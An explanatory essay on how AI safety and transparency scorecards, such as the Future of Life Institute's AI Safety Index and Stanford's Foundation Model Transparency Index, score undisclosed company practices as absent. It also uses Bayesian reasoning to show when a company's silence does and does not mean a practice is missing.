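# Treating undisclosed safety practices as absent when scoring AI companies

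## What a zero can mean on a safety scorecard

In AI governance, a scorecard is a published rating, index or tracker that compares AI companies on safety or transparency. The best-known ones come from nonprofits and university researchers. These raters can't inspect a company's offices or demand its files, so they work mostly from what companies choose to publish: safety policies, research papers, and the "model cards" that accompany a new AI model and describe its tests and limits. Every rater eventually finds no evidence of some practice and still has to enter a score, which is usually zero. The *zero-credit rule* is the convention of scoring a practice as absent when raters find too little public evidence of it.

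A *practice* here means something a company does for safety, such as testing a model for dangerous capabilities or restricting access to its weights (the learned numbers that make up the model, so anyone who copies them has the model). Raters score each company separately on *indicators*, each of which is one question. The *AI Safety Index* (2026), from the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit concerned with large-scale technological risks, has 37 indicators in six domains. One covers controlled trials of how much a model helps people do harm, and another covers the quality of a company's whistleblowing policy. The index gives each of nine companies a letter grade. Anthropic came first with a C+, and xAI, DeepSeek and Mistral failed.

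Many kinds of people read these grades. The New York Times, the Financial Times and Reuters all covered the December 2025 edition, according to the Future of Life Institute. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier AI Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025), from the French nonprofit SaferAI, names regulators, investors, campaigners and firms that build on AI models as audiences for its ratings. *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Wan, Klyman and colleagues, 2025) reports that the first edition of the index, in 2023, informed the transparency requirements of the EU's AI Act. The meaning of a zero matters because most of these readers probably see only a grade or a headline, not the evidence behind it.

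### From indicators to a score

Most numerical scorecards are weighted averages:

S = Σ wᵢ xᵢ

Here xᵢ is the company's score on indicator i, from 0 (nothing) to 1 (full marks), and wᵢ is the weight that raters give the indicator. The weights add up to 1, so the overall score S also lies between 0 and 1. Stelling and colleagues used 65 criteria, weighted by their judgement of each one's importance, and gave overall scores from 8% (Cohere) to 34% (Anthropic). Wan and colleagues' index has 100 yes-or-no indicators worth one point each, so every weight is 1/100. The Future of Life Institute's grading fits the formula only loosely, because its seven reviewers grade whole domains and weigh the indicators as they see fit. But they still have to decide what value to give an empty row in the evidence.

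The zero-credit rule enters at xᵢ. Whenever evidence is missing, xᵢ = 0.

Let qᵢ be the score a company would get on indicator i if raters could see everything, and suppose that xᵢ = qᵢ for indicators with good evidence. For the others, the rule replaces qᵢ with 0, so the published score falls short of the full-information score by the sum of wᵢqᵢ over all the indicators without evidence. None of those terms can be negative, so missing evidence either lowers the score or, where the practice really is absent, leaves it unchanged. Errors in a company's favour must come from elsewhere, chiefly from companies that overstate what they do. The Future of Life Institute concedes that it cannot verify individual claims and has to assume that official reports are truthful.

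Suppose there are ten equally weighted indicators. A company that carries out eight of the practices in full but documents only three gets 0.3 instead of 0.8. A company that carries out three and says that it does not do the other seven also gets 0.3. The two differ in *coverage*, the share of indicators on which there is enough evidence to score a company. Coverage is 30% for the first company and 100% for the second, but a scorecard that prints only the score S doesn't show this.

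### Four situations behind the same number

*Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* (Wang, Huang and colleagues, 2025) is unusually exact about what its zeros mean. It scores 16 companies on 30 yes-or-no indicators, drawn from the safety promises that companies made to the US government from 2023 onwards. A 1 means that the researchers found public documents from the company sufficient to show that it had kept that part of the promise. A 0 means that they found insufficient documents or none. Although the title is a question about companies' conduct, a zero records the result of a search, and at least four different situations can produce that result.

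**The practice is absent.** In this case, the zero is accurate. Outsiders can be sure of this when the practice is publishing something. Stelling and colleagues list six companies, including Mistral and Zhipu AI, that promised at a 2024 summit in Seoul to publish safety frameworks (policies on how they would manage catastrophic risks) and had not done so. Outsiders can't be sure that internal testing or staff access controls are absent, because a company can have them without disclosing them.

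**The practice exists but the company has not disclosed it.** Outsiders cannot normally observe this, but a change of method can reveal it. For the first Foundation Model Transparency Index, the researchers searched for public information themselves. For the second, they asked companies to submit a report on every indicator. *The 2024 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2024) reports that companies released new information on an average of 16.6 of the 100 indicators, which raised the average score by 14.2 points. For example, AI21 Labs and Writer disclosed the carbon emissions from building their main models for the first time. The companies must have already had at least some of this information before they disclosed it. But many of the new disclosures concern data, computing power and labour, so the figure is not an estimate of how many *safety* practices go unreported.

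**The company has disclosed the practice too vaguely to count.** OpenAI and Anthropic both have programmes that pay outsiders for finding flaws in their AI systems. Wan and colleagues gave OpenAI the point for this but withheld it from Anthropic, which had not disclosed key terms of its programme. Raters decide how much detail is enough, and they sometimes change the requirement. Earlier editions of the same index gave a point for any clear description of several of a model's capabilities, even an incomplete one. The 2025 edition requires a list of the capabilities that the developer specifically optimised for in the later stages of training. A company's score could therefore fall from 1 to 0 even if its published description stayed the same.

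**The company has disclosed the practice, but the rater has missed it.** Even specialists who spend weeks searching can miss relevant material. For six companies that submitted no report of their own in 2025, Wan and colleagues ran an AI search agent alongside such a team. The agent found relevant material that the humans had overlooked on 8 to 17 indicators per company, with an average of 13. The humans found material that the agent had overlooked on 4 to 16, with an average of 8. Not every find would have changed a score. Wang and colleagues partly blame the companies, which often remove old documents from their websites or bury important ones several layers deep.

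Letting companies respond to their scores reduces the errors. After Wan and colleagues sent out their first round of scores, companies clarified, corrected or updated their disclosures on an average of about 19 indicators each, and scores rose by 9.7 points. The final average was about 41. Some of the rise came from documents the scorers had overlooked and some from vague documents that companies then explained, but it is hard to tell how much came from each.

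"Not applicable" differs from all four because the question does not fit the company. A firm whose models produce only text, for example, has no videos to watermark. Neither 0 nor 1 describes it, and the clean solution is to drop the indicator for that company and rescale the remaining weights so that they add up to 1. Raters do not always do this, and scoring an inapplicable indicator can push a company's score in either direction. Wang and colleagues counted the watermarking indicators as satisfied for companies that make no audio or visual models. The average score on the watermarking promise was 92.2% across all 16 companies, against 83.9% among the eight that make such models. They also point out that a promise to secure model weights is a poor fit for companies that largely do not develop models, and some of the zeros on that promise may be there for this reason.

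### Measuring disclosure and measuring safety

A *transparency index* measures what companies disclose, so a zero for an undisclosed practice can be accurate. On a *safety index*, which measures how good the practices are, the same zero can be a mistake.

Larkfield is an invented company whose staff spend two months before each release testing whether the new model could help someone make a biological weapon or break into computer networks. Outside specialists check the results, and Larkfield has twice held a model back because of the results, but it publishes nothing about any of this.

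A rater compiling a transparency index checks whether Larkfield has published the results of its tests for dangerous capabilities. It has not, so the rater gives it a zero. The zero would be correct even if Larkfield had tested for two years instead of two months, because the indicator covers only the public record, which the rater has observed directly.

A rater compiling a safety index asks whether Larkfield tests its models for dangerous capabilities. Larkfield tests them thoroughly but has not disclosed this. The entry under the zero-credit rule is zero again, but this time it is an *imputation*, a value filled in for something the rater has not observed. Imputations are a normal part of statistics and can be right. If Larkfield had done no testing, the same zero would have been true. The rater cannot tell from outside which case it is.

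| What lies behind the zero | In a transparency index | In a safety index |
|---|---|---|
| Practice absent, company silent | Correct | Correct |
| Practice exists, undisclosed | Correct | False |
| Disclosed too vaguely | Correct, if the standard of detail is reasonable | Possibly false |
| Disclosed, but the rater missed it | False | False |
| Not applicable | Meaningless | Meaningless |

Transparency and safety indexes also differ in how they score a company that admits it does nothing. On a transparency index, the admission can earn full marks. *The 2024 Foundation Model Transparency Index* reports that developers who release their model weights openly often lost points on indicators about safeguards built into the model because they did not explicitly state that they had applied none. In a safety index, the same admission ought to earn a zero, and that zero would be better founded than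 Larkfield's.

Most real scorecards measure a mix of what companies disclose and what they do. In the Future of Life Institute's index, ten of the 37 indicators are in a domain called Information Sharing, where a zero for silence is often fair. The Risk Assessment domain is supposed to cover what companies have done, but one of its six indicators measures how openly they describe their methods for drawing out a model's dangerous abilities. All the indicators count toward one overall grade. The institute says that poor transparency is hard to tell apart from poor strategy and implementation, because companies control what they disclose.

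Stelling and colleagues score the commitments that companies have written into their safety frameworks, giving 0% when a criterion is "not mentioned at all". They accept that a company with strong internal practices might score lower than one with weaker practices and clearer documents. However, they argue that companies ought to document these criteria in public, so a low score means that the framework, taken at face value, probably describes inadequate risk management. That claim about a document is defensible, but headlines can turn it into a claim about a company's practices. When SaferAI released ratings of this type in July 2025, Semafor's headline was *AI risk management practices are severely lacking* (2025), although the article explained that 0% stood for a principle the framework did not mention. The University of Cambridge's *Most AI bots lack basic safety disclosures, study finds*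 kept closer to the evidence. It reported that developers had published formal safety documents for only four of thirty AI agents (systems that carry out tasks such as booking travel), and it presented this as a failure to disclose. eWeek's *No Major AI Lab Tops C+ in 2026 AI Safety Index* (2026) warned business readers that the grades were "not certifications of how safely individual models perform in production".

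### The case for the rule and the case against it

Defenders of zero credit argue that outsiders must be able to check a claim before they reward it. If raters gave points for private assurances, the points would go to whichever company made the boldest ones. Larkfield could also end its zero by publishing a report. Wang and colleagues consider this fair because companies "control their scores by deciding what information to publish". They therefore used only what each company had directly disclosed, and ignored leaks, press reports and outside analysis. Every company then faces the same test, and raters don't have to guess which silent company is conscientious. Some reasons for silence are better than others, though, and protecting model weights from thieves is the obvious example.

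Critics answer that a safety index that scores undisclosed practices as absent can publish a falsehood. A customer who reads that Larkfield scores zero on testing, and signs with a competitor that tests less but discloses more about its testing, has been misled. Critics also object to the incentives. If only documents earn points, a company can raise its score by producing documents, even if it changes nothing about how it builds and releases models. Stelling and colleagues acknowledge that public ratings may encourage companies to make strong commitments mainly for their reputation. They give the example of xAI, which committed in its framework to share evaluation results and then released Grok 4 without a model card.

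## How current scorecards score what they cannot see

The zero-credit rule has no standard form. Each team of raters decides which sources to accept, how much detail to require and what to record when a search finds nothing. These decisions differ so much that a company that doesn't disclose its safety practices can fail on one scorecard, get some credit on another and be left out of a third.

### Counting only what the company publishes

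Wang and colleagues have the strictest rule on evidence. The White House's text was three pages long and often vague, so they split its eight commitments into 30 indicators, each a verbatim excerpt. Scoring the 16 companies that had signed took 480 decisions. They collected each company's own blog posts, research papers, model cards and policies, and used Perplexity, an AI search service, to look for documents they had missed. They stopped collecting on December 31, 2024, which put Apple at a disadvantage because it had signed only that July, while the other 15 companies had signed in 2023.

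Scorers could find a relevant document and still withhold the point. One promise was to empower "trust and safety" teams, the staff who deal with abuse of a company's products. To earn the point, a company had to say that it had such a team and show in its documents that the team had adequate resources or the authority to address risks. Only Google and Inflection passed. OpenAI got a zero, although it had the highest total, 25 points out of 30. Inflection passed because it had described what its safety staff could do in enough detail to satisfy the scorers, which does not show that they had more power than OpenAI's.

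Scorers have to judge how much detail is enough, and the two researchers who independently scored every pair often disagreed. They gave the same score to 363 of the 480 pairs, or 75.6%. A little over half of the final scores were 1s, so two people scoring at random would have agreed about half the time. The researchers' agreement was therefore about midway between chance and perfect. The whole team then discussed the other 117 pairs and settled on a score for each. They attribute the disagreements to the ambiguous commitments, which fitted some companies better than others, and to the uneven detail of companies' documents. Some of the published zeros must be pairs that one of the two researchers had first scored 1.

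Wang and colleagues publish a justification for every score, so readers who check can tell whether a zero reflects a document with too little detail or a search that found nothing. The percentages that most people see don't show this difference.

Only one of the eight commitments, on public reporting, required companies to publish anything, and it accounts for seven of the 30 indicators. The researchers acknowledge that on the other 23, a company could fully keep its commitment and still score zero because it disclosed nothing. They also note that some companies may not be free to publish the information because they shared it with a government or another company.

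The indicator on sharing information with governments is awkward because the scorers wanted public evidence that a company shared *non-public* information. OpenAI and Anthropic passed because they had agreements that let the US AI Safety Institute, a government body, test their models directly. The other 14 companies got zeros, and would have got them even if they had briefed officials in confidence and kept the briefings secret.

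Wang and colleagues defend the rule by arguing that the commitments were high-profile and public, and that the companies say they favour transparency. They add that companies could probably publish more without harming their finances, reputation or security. These are good reasons for companies to publish, but they aren't evidence about what a company does when it discloses nothing.

The method is generous in one respect, because a company that took a step towards a commitment got the point even if it also acted against the commitment. Meta got the point for protecting children because it works with two child-protection organisations, although the researchers note that end-to-end encryption on its platforms prevents the detection of child sexual exploitation. The scorers check whether a document shows that the company did something and don't weigh the rest of its conduct, so a score of 1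 can be too high for much the same reason that a 0 can be too low.

*MIT Technology Review* provides a rough outside check on the results. On the first anniversary of the commitments, it asked the first seven signatories what they had done, and six replied. Wang and colleagues say their findings largely agree with the magazine's, which is mildly reassuring about the broad pattern. But the magazine had only brief replies from the companies and did not score the companies on each indicator, so its findings can't establish whether any particular zero is right.

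### Questions that do not fit the company

Wang and colleagues automatically give four watermarking points to companies without audio or image models, which can distort comparisons between companies. Apple makes such models, got none of these points, and scored 4 out of 30 overall. If it had made no such models, it would have scored 8 with no improvement in its conduct.

Stability AI, which also makes such models, has 11 points. A text-only company that satisfied seven of the 26 other indicators would also have 11 points, so both would score 36.7%. Dropping the four inapplicable indicators and rescaling the rest would give the text-only company 7 out of 26, or 26.9%.

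The promise to secure model weights, which has three indicators, has the opposite effect for firms that develop few models of their own. Questions that don't fit a company can raise its score on one promise by up to 13.3 percentage points and lower its score on another by 10. Wang and colleagues recommend that governments write future commitments for particular companies or for particular layers of the AI supply chain. That would remove most of the problem, but it wouldn't help anyone scoring the 2023 promises as they stand.

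### Credit for saying no

Wan and colleagues score companies that develop foundation models, the large general-purpose models behind chatbots and many other products. They measure disclosure, so a company should get 1 if it answers a question and 0 if it doesn't, though they define an answer more broadly than one might expect.

Stanford University's Center for Research on Foundation Models (CRFM), which hosts the index, publishes each company's answers beside its scores. According to CRFM's *IBM Transparency Report*, IBM does not train its Granite models on its customers' prompts. Saying so earned IBM two points, one for naming its sources of usage data and one for explaining how it notifies the users concerned, a question that IBM answered with "not applicable". IBM also said it had acquired no new human-generated data, which earned it three more points, one each for the sources of such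 data, the instructions given to the people who make it, and those people's pay and protections. These two statements about things IBM does not do earned it five of the index's 100 points, while xAI scored 14 in total.

Companies can earn points for information they cannot give. IBM's contract with one data supplier, Webhose, forbids it to disclose what it pays, and IBM got the point on compensation after saying so. Under the scoring notes, any developer gets the point on data workers if it says it is not aware of their conditions. In the 2025 edition, Wan and colleagues also began giving points to companies that lack a figure, such as the energy use of a rented data centre, if they say so and name the party that has it.

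A transparency index can reasonably give a company credit for disclosing that it doesn't do something. Someone who wants to know how IBM treats its data workers gets a complete answer when IBM says it used none on this project. Giving credit for such disclosures also makes zeros easier to interpret, because a company that does nothing can avoid a zero by saying so.

However, some indicators require more than an answer. One covers whether the developer evaluates the model's risks before release and publishes the results when the model comes out. A company that honestly said it does no such evaluation would probably not get that point. The indicators on bug bounties (payments to outsiders who find flaws) and on a body that reviews models before release have similar wording. On these, a zero can again mean either that the practice is absent or that the company has not disclosed it. The indicator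 on whistleblowers differs because it covers only whether the company discloses a protection policy.

Negative answers also depend on who fills in the form. In 2025, seven companies, including IBM, wrote their own reports. They had four weeks, plus up to two more on request. For six others, including Anthropic, DeepSeek and xAI, the researchers compiled a report from public documents. Stanford CRFM's *Anthropic Transparency Report*, for example, answers the data acquisition question with a passage from the system card (a long model card) for Claude 4, which earned Anthropic the point.

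This works well for things a company does. But companies seldom publish lists of things they don't do, so when outsiders compile the report, a company that avoids a practice without saying so is probably more likely to get a zero. Companies can reduce this risk by correcting their draft scores, but only if they find the time to reply.

The transparency index's two scorers agreed on 89.4% of 1,300 pairs, more often than Wang and colleagues' scorers did. After the same rough correction for chance, this is about three-quarters of the way from chance agreement to perfect agreement. The difference is not surprising, because each indicator in the index comes with a sample answer and notes on what is sufficient, whereas Wang and colleagues had to work out what the White House meant by "empower".

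Some companies that submit no report receive no score, which is the best available result for a company that expects to do badly. Wan and colleagues contacted 23 developers, and Stanford CRFM's *The Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2025) puts the share that agreed to submit a report at 30%, down from 74% the year before. Of the 16 that submitted nothing, the researchers scored six because of their importance to the industry and left out the other ten. xAI and Midjourney therefore share last place with 14 points each, while Apple, Microsoft and Nvidia, which declined to take part, have no score.

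### Leaving the blank to reviewers

The Future of Life Institute considers far more evidence than either team of academics. Its staff collect company documents, press reports, results from outside safety tests and assessments by research organisations, and they say that investigative journalism revealed undisclosed practices. In April 2026 they also emailed the companies a 35-question survey on subjects that companies tend not to write about, including 16 questions on whistleblowing. Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta, OpenAI and Z.ai (formerly Zhipu AI) answered it. Alibaba Cloud, DeepSeek, Mistral and xAI did not, although xAI had answered the previous survey.

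Larkfield, the invented company that tests thoroughly and publishes nothing, could easily get credit by answering the survey, because a company's answers count as evidence even if it has never published the information elsewhere. Only Anthropic and OpenAI had published whistleblowing policies, but reviewers could also consider material from Meta and Google DeepMind, including policy details given in the survey and related material such as a harassment policy with an anonymous hotline. However, the institute prints the survey answers in full, so they are not confidential.

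Ignoring the survey can lower a company's score in two ways. Taking part is one of the ten indicators in the Information Sharing domain, and not taking part also leaves gaps in the evidence for other domains. Nobody can calculate how much this affects the score, because the seven reviewers have no fixed weights for the indicators within a domain.

The reviewers are also free to decide how to treat missing evidence. The institute gives them a grading scale with absolute standards, but its description of the process sets no value for an empty row. On whistleblowing, for example, some reviewers found "not much to evaluate" at DeepSeek, Z.ai and Mistral, while others pointed out that there were no reports of whistleblowing or retaliation at these companies either.

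Both observations are true, but neither is enough to determine the grade. A lack of recorded complaints may mean that staff have nothing to complain about or that they have no safe way to complain, and it is difficult to tell which without a known reporting channel.

All three companies got an F for the domain, Governance and Accountability, but readers can't tell from the F how the disagreement ended. The institute turns letters into numbers (F is 0, D− is 0.7 and D is 1), averages them across reviewers and turns the average back into a letter. If two reviewers gave an F and a third gave a D, the average would be 0.33, which is still an F. Individual grades are confidential, so the more charitable reviewers may have given these companies some credit or none. The domain also has an indicator on company structure, which may have lowered the grades independently.

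Alibaba Cloud got a D−, one step above the three companies with no reported incidents, even though reviewers cited a documented case in which it retaliated against a whistleblower who reported sexual assault. Other evidence must have counted in its favour, but it still finished ahead of companies the reviewers knew very little about.

When a company had no published safety framework, reviewers sometimes gave credit for other evidence. DeepSeek, Z.ai, Alibaba Cloud and Mistral have not published one, so a strict zero-credit rule would give all four an F. The reviewers gave them a little credit for signing public safety commitments, and gave Z.ai and Alibaba Cloud a little more for having dedicated safety teams. Those two got a D−, one step below the D given to xAI, which has published a framework.

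Chinese law also affects the grades. The institute gives reviewers a summary of the relevant Chinese rules, because companies in China make fewer voluntary safety commitments than American ones and work under more government rules and standards. It says that the ratings of Z.ai, Alibaba Cloud and DeepSeek largely reflect this regulatory environment. In effect, the reviewers impute each company's practices from what the state expects of every company. This may well be more accurate than treating undisclosed practices as absent, but it depends on how well the state enforces its rules, and it cannot distinguish a company that does the minimum from one that does more.

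The institute avoids some blanks through its choice of questions. It looked for indicators on which it could see meaningful differences between companies, and it left out spending on protecting model weights because companies rarely disclose it. This spares companies an undeserved zero, but it also means that an important practice has no effect on the grade.

The index's wording is not always as cautious as its own warning that poor transparency and poor practice are hard to tell apart. For xAI, it reports "no evidence of a meaningful safety team", which fairly describes a search that found nothing. But it also states outright that no company conducts human uplift trials, which measure how much a model helps people do harm, on the flagship models in the index. That may be correct, but the evidence is mainly that no company has reported such a trial.

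### Scorecards that stay closer to the documents

The Future of Life Institute grades safety frameworks using SaferAI's indicators and the evidence SaferAI's staff have collected, but its own reviewers decide the scores. When a company's documents leave something out, SaferAI can therefore give an automatic 0% while the institute gives a more lenient grade, because its reviewers may notice a safety team that no framework mentions.

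AI Lab Watch, a site by Zach Stein-Perlman, assessed how leading companies were working to avert catastrophic risks. It began in 2024, and the Future of Life Institute dates its last update to September 2025. The institute still uses the site's record of companies' safety research, but that record omits some of the nine companies in the institute's index and everything published after the last update. Copying it unchanged would have carried these gaps into the index and made some companies look as if they had done no research simply because nobody had checked. The institute's staff therefore added the missing companies and later papers themselves.

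The AI Agent Index, the survey behind the University of Cambridge's figure of four agents in thirty, counts published safety documents and does not turn the count into a grade. A search can support that figure without any assumption about what developers do in private.

| Scorecard | Evidence that counts | Result when there is none | What the result means |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wang and colleagues | The company's own publications | 0, but full marks on watermarking if the company makes no audio or image models | Researchers found no document, or none with enough detail |
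| Wan and colleagues | The company's own report, or public documents that the researchers find | 0, but on some indicators a company gets 1 for saying that it does not do something | The company has not given a sufficient answer |
| Future of Life Institute | Company documents, survey answers, press reports and outside tests | Each reviewer decides | Depends on the reviewer |
| Stelling and colleagues (SaferAI) | The company's published safety framework | 0% | The framework does not mention the practice |
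| AI Agent Index (safety documents) | Published documents | The agent counts as lacking a document | Researchers found no document |

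## What silence says about whether a practice exists

A company's silence about a practice is normally some evidence that the practice is absent, because a company without it has nothing to disclose. The strength of that evidence depends heavily on how often companies that have the practice disclose it. If nearly all of them do, a rater who finds no disclosure can be fairly confident that the practice is absent, but if few of them do, the rater has learned very little.

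### The probability behind a blank

Let p be the probability that a company has the practice, as judged before anyone looks for evidence. Let d be the *disclosure rate*, the share of companies with the practice that say publicly that they have it. Assume for now that no company claims a practice it lacks and that the rater finds every disclosure. Of all companies, a share p(1 − d) have the practice and keep quiet about it, and a share 1 − p don't have it. The probability that a silent company has the practice is therefore

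P(exists | silence) = p(1 − d) / (p(1 − d) + 1 − p)

This is Bayes' rule, the standard formula for revising a probability in light of evidence. Suppose 60 of 100 companies test their models for dangerous capabilities (p = 0.6), and 54 of those 60 disclose it (d = 0.9). The other 46 companies are silent: 40 that don't test and 6 that do. The probability that a silent company tests is therefore 6/46, or about 0.13, which is close to the zero it would be scored.

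If d = 0.2, only 12 of the 60 companies that test disclose it. Of the 88 silent companies, 48 test, so the probability that a silent company tests is about 0.55. This is only slightly below the rater's initial estimate of 0.6, and it means a score of zero is more likely to be wrong than right.

| Probability that a silent company has the practice | d = 0.2 | d = 0.5 | d = 0.9 |
|---|---|---|---|
| p = 0.3 | 0.26 | 0.18 | 0.04 |
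| p = 0.6 | 0.55 | 0.43 | 0.13 |
| p = 0.9 | 0.88 | 0.82 | 0.47 |

The starting probability, p, matters as much as the disclosure rate, d. If nine companies in ten have a practice and 90% of those disclose it, a silent company still has about a 47% chance of having it. A zero is more likely wrong than right when d is below 2 − 1/p, which is one-third for p = 0.6 and about 0.89 for p = 0.9. If p is a half or less, absence is always the better guess. The zero-credit rule is therefore most accurate for rare practices that companies like to publicise, and least accurate for routine ones that most companies have but few think worth mentioning.

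Raters don't know p or d, only the share of companies that disclose, which is p times d. The same scorecard, with 54 companies in 100 disclosing their testing, could therefore come from very different industries. If 60 companies test and 90% of them disclose it, 6 of the 46 silent companies test, so the probability that a silent company tests is 0.13. If 90 test and 60% of them disclose it, 36 of the 46 silent companies test and the probability is 0.78.

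Wang and colleagues credited two of their 16 companies with sharing non-public information with governments and gave the other 14 zeros. All 14 zeros are accurate if only those two companies shared such information, but six are wrong if eight companies did. A more thorough search for public documents can't show which is true if the other companies that shared information never published anything about it.

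### When some claims are false

Companies do sometimes claim more than they do. Let f be the probability that a company without the practice says that it has it. The formula becomes

P(exists | silence) = p(1 − d) / (p(1 − d) + (1 − p)(1 − f))

False claims make silence weaker evidence of absence, because some companies without the practice claim to have it. With p = 0.6, d = 0.9 and f = 0.2, the probability that a silent company has the practice rises only from 0.13 to 0.16. With d = 0.2 and f = 0.2, it is 0.6, the same as p. Companies with and without the practice are equally likely to claim it in that case, so the rater learns nothing from a claim or from silence. If f were higher than d, silence would be weak evidence that a company has the practice.

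The scores of 1 lose more accuracy. When d = 0.9 and f = 0.2, a company that claims the practice has it with probability 0.87. When both are 0.2, the probability falls to 0.6, so a rater who accepts companies' claims gives undeserved credit four times in ten.

Nobody has measured f for AI companies, but raters don't treat it as zero. The Future of Life Institute concluded in July 2026 that stated commitments were "an unreliable proxy for actual safety practice", citing gaps between what the leaders of Google DeepMind, OpenAI and xAI said and how the companies behaved. Wang and colleagues also warn that a company can say it will follow voluntary measures and then change nothing.

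Raters can guard against false claims by asking for detail. A false sentence carries little risk for a company, but invented test results are risky because outsiders can rerun many of the tests on a released model. However, honest companies with thin write-ups will also fail a demanding standard. Suppose a stricter standard cuts f from 0.2 to 0.02 and also cuts d, now counting only disclosures that pass, from 0.9 to 0.6. A company that gets the point now has the practice with probability 0.98, up from 0.87, and a company that gets a zero has it with probability 0.38, up from 0.16. The stricter standard therefore makes 1s more reliable and 0s less reliable as a guide to what companies do.

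### Why the disclosure rate varies

The value of d depends on the practice and on what the company stands to gain or lose by talking about it, so no single value applies to a whole company or to the industry.

Marketing raises d. Wang and colleagues found that all 16 companies they studied reported what their models could do, and they attribute this to market forces. Some safety practices also need publicity to work. A bounty for finding flaws attracts few reports if nobody has heard of it, so d should be close to 1 for bounties. Eight of the 16 companies scored zero on both bounty indicators, and those zeros are probably among the more accurate ones on the scorecard. The main exceptions would be companies whose bounties are open only to invited researchers or described too vaguely to count.

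Publishing risk assessments can also hurt a company's business. In *DeepSeek AI conducts undisclosed risk evaluation amid heightened Chinese regulatory scrutiny*, Chang and Hsiao cite Sarah Sun of the AI Governance Exchange, a nonprofit in Singapore, who notes that American companies publish risk assessments partly to support fundraising. Chinese companies tend to avoid the subject, because it is hard to win over regulators and investors in China with a model that looks risky. If that is right, an American company is much more likely than a Chinese one to disclose the same test.

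A legal duty to disclose should raise d for every company it covers, if someone enforces it. xAI's *Frontier Artificial Intelligence Framework* (2025) states that it complies with California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, and xAI's *Grok 4.20 Model Card* (2026) covers tests for dangerous capabilities "in accordance with" that framework. The law only partly explains this disclosure, because xAI had published a card with such tests before California passed the law.

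In the 2026 card, xAI names three subjects for these tests: weapons of mass destruction, cybersecurity and harmful manipulation. The Future of Life Institute later criticised the company for having no data on whether its models can do AI research and development. A test missing from a company's published list is probably one that it didn't run, but outsiders can infer much less about any particular test if the company publishes no list.

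Other reasons for silence have little to do with how good the practice is. Writing up internal work for outsiders takes staff time, which a small company may prefer to spend on the work itself. Security needs and confidentiality agreements can also keep a company from disclosing a practice.

A company's silence is stronger evidence that it lacks a practice after someone has asked about the practice directly. Suppose only 20% of companies with a practice mention it unprompted, and half of the rest would confirm it if asked. Asking then raises the disclosure rate from 0.2 to 0.6. With p = 0.6, a company that still says nothing has the practice with probability 0.38, compared with 0.55 if nobody had asked. However, four of the nine companies in the Future of Life Institute's latest index ignored its entire survey. Each probably made one decision about the whole survey, so its blanks shouldn't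 count as dozens of separate signs of absence.

The strength of silence as evidence also depends on how well the rater searches. If 90% of companies with the practice disclose it and the rater finds 80% of those disclosures, the rater sees disclosures from only 72% of the companies that have the practice. The probability that an apparently silent company has the practice is then 30%, rather than the 13% it would be if the rater found every disclosure. Silence is also weak evidence on the day a model is released, and much stronger a year later, because Google and OpenAI have both released models before publishing the accompanying safety reports.

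### Missing not at random

Statisticians call data *missing at random* when, among cases with the same recorded data, the chance that a value is missing doesn't depend on the value itself. If a rater lost a tenth of its files in a flood, the lost scores would probably resemble the surviving ones, and the rater could estimate them from the rest. Data are *missing not at random* when the chance that a value is missing depends on the value even among such cases.

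If no company makes false claims, silence about a safety practice is evidence that the practice is absent, because companies without it are always silent and companies with it are silent only some of the time. Test results probably affect disclosure too, since a company has more reason to withhold bad results than good ones.

Averaging over many companies doesn't solve this. Averaging cancels out errors that are as likely to be too high as too low, but the zero-credit rule's errors on undisclosed practices are all too low. With p = 0.6 and d = 0.2, the average score is expected to be 0.12 instead of 0.6 whether the scorecard covers 16 companies or 1,600, though with 1,600 it will usually be closer to 0.12.

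Leaving silent companies out of the average is no better. If no company makes false claims, every company left in has the practice, so the average is 1. Filling in the blanks with the average of the companies that disclosed also gives 1.

Comparisons between groups have the same problem. Wang and colleagues found that the six members of the Frontier Model Forum, an industry association, averaged 74.4%, against 40.7% for the other ten companies. Members may well do more, but the same gap could appear if both groups did exactly the same and the non-members' disclosure rate were 55% of the members'. The Forum publishes technical reports meant partly to help companies comply with voluntary commitments, and these reports might improve what its members do, what they write down, or both.

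The researchers found a similar gap between the seven companies that signed the White House commitments in July 2023, which averaged 69.0%, and the eight that signed that September, which averaged 44.6%. Both groups had had more than 15 months to publish their documents, so the researchers suspect that the early signatories' practices fit the commitments better. That is reasonable, but the groups could differ in disclosure for reasons other than time. The early group includes Google, Microsoft, Amazon and Meta, which can afford more people to write up their practices.

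Averaging over the indicators for one company doesn't help much either, since a company with a policy of publishing little will leave blanks everywhere. A rater also can't simply estimate one disclosure rate for each company, because a company can be open about its data and say nothing about its risk tests. Stanford CRFM's *DeepSeek Transparency Report* quotes DeepSeek's unusually frank account of its training data, in which the company admits that some of the web pages it used contained many answers generated by OpenAI's models.

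### Cases in which more came out later

The best way to check whether silence means a practice is absent is to find companies that were silent and learn afterwards what they had been doing. The clearest example is xAI's Grok 4, released on July 9, 2025 without a system card. Nolan (2025), in *Elon Musk released xAI’s Grok 4 without any safety reports*, notes that leading companies typically publish such a report with their most advanced models. xAI did not answer Fortune magazine's questions about whether one existed.

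Samuel Marks, a safety researcher at Anthropic, called xAI's conduct reckless. According to Futurism's *Ring The Alarm*, Marks added that Google and OpenAI at least did something to assess safety before release and document what they found, and that "xAI does not". Dan Hendrycks of the Center for AI Safety, who advises xAI, replied that it was "false" to suggest that the company had run no tests for dangerous capabilities. Hendrycks gave no results, so outsiders could either infer from xAI's silence that it had run no such tests or take its adviser's word that it had.

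On August 20, six weeks after releasing Grok 4, xAI published test results for biology, chemistry and cybersecurity in its *Grok 4 Model Card* (2025). On a test of troubleshooting in virology laboratories, the model scored 60% or 71%, depending on the version, compared with 22.1% for human experts. xAI also mentions that a third party had tested the model's ability to carry out cyberattacks.

The card supports Hendrycks's claim but doesn't quite prove it. xAI doesn't give the dates of the tests, so it could have run some or all of them after the release, or even after the criticism. The card does show that xAI had run the tests by August 20. Anyone who had concluded in July that xAI didn't test for dangerous capabilities at all would have needed to revise that view within weeks.

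The conclusion was defensible when people drew it. An observer who started from p = 0.6 and took d to be 0.9, because so many rivals published, would have given xAI a 13% chance of having tested. The weaker step was applying the industry's disclosure rate to xAI, which had also published no safety tests for earlier versions of Grok. That record was a reason to use a lower d, but also a lower p, because a company that never reports tests may never run any.

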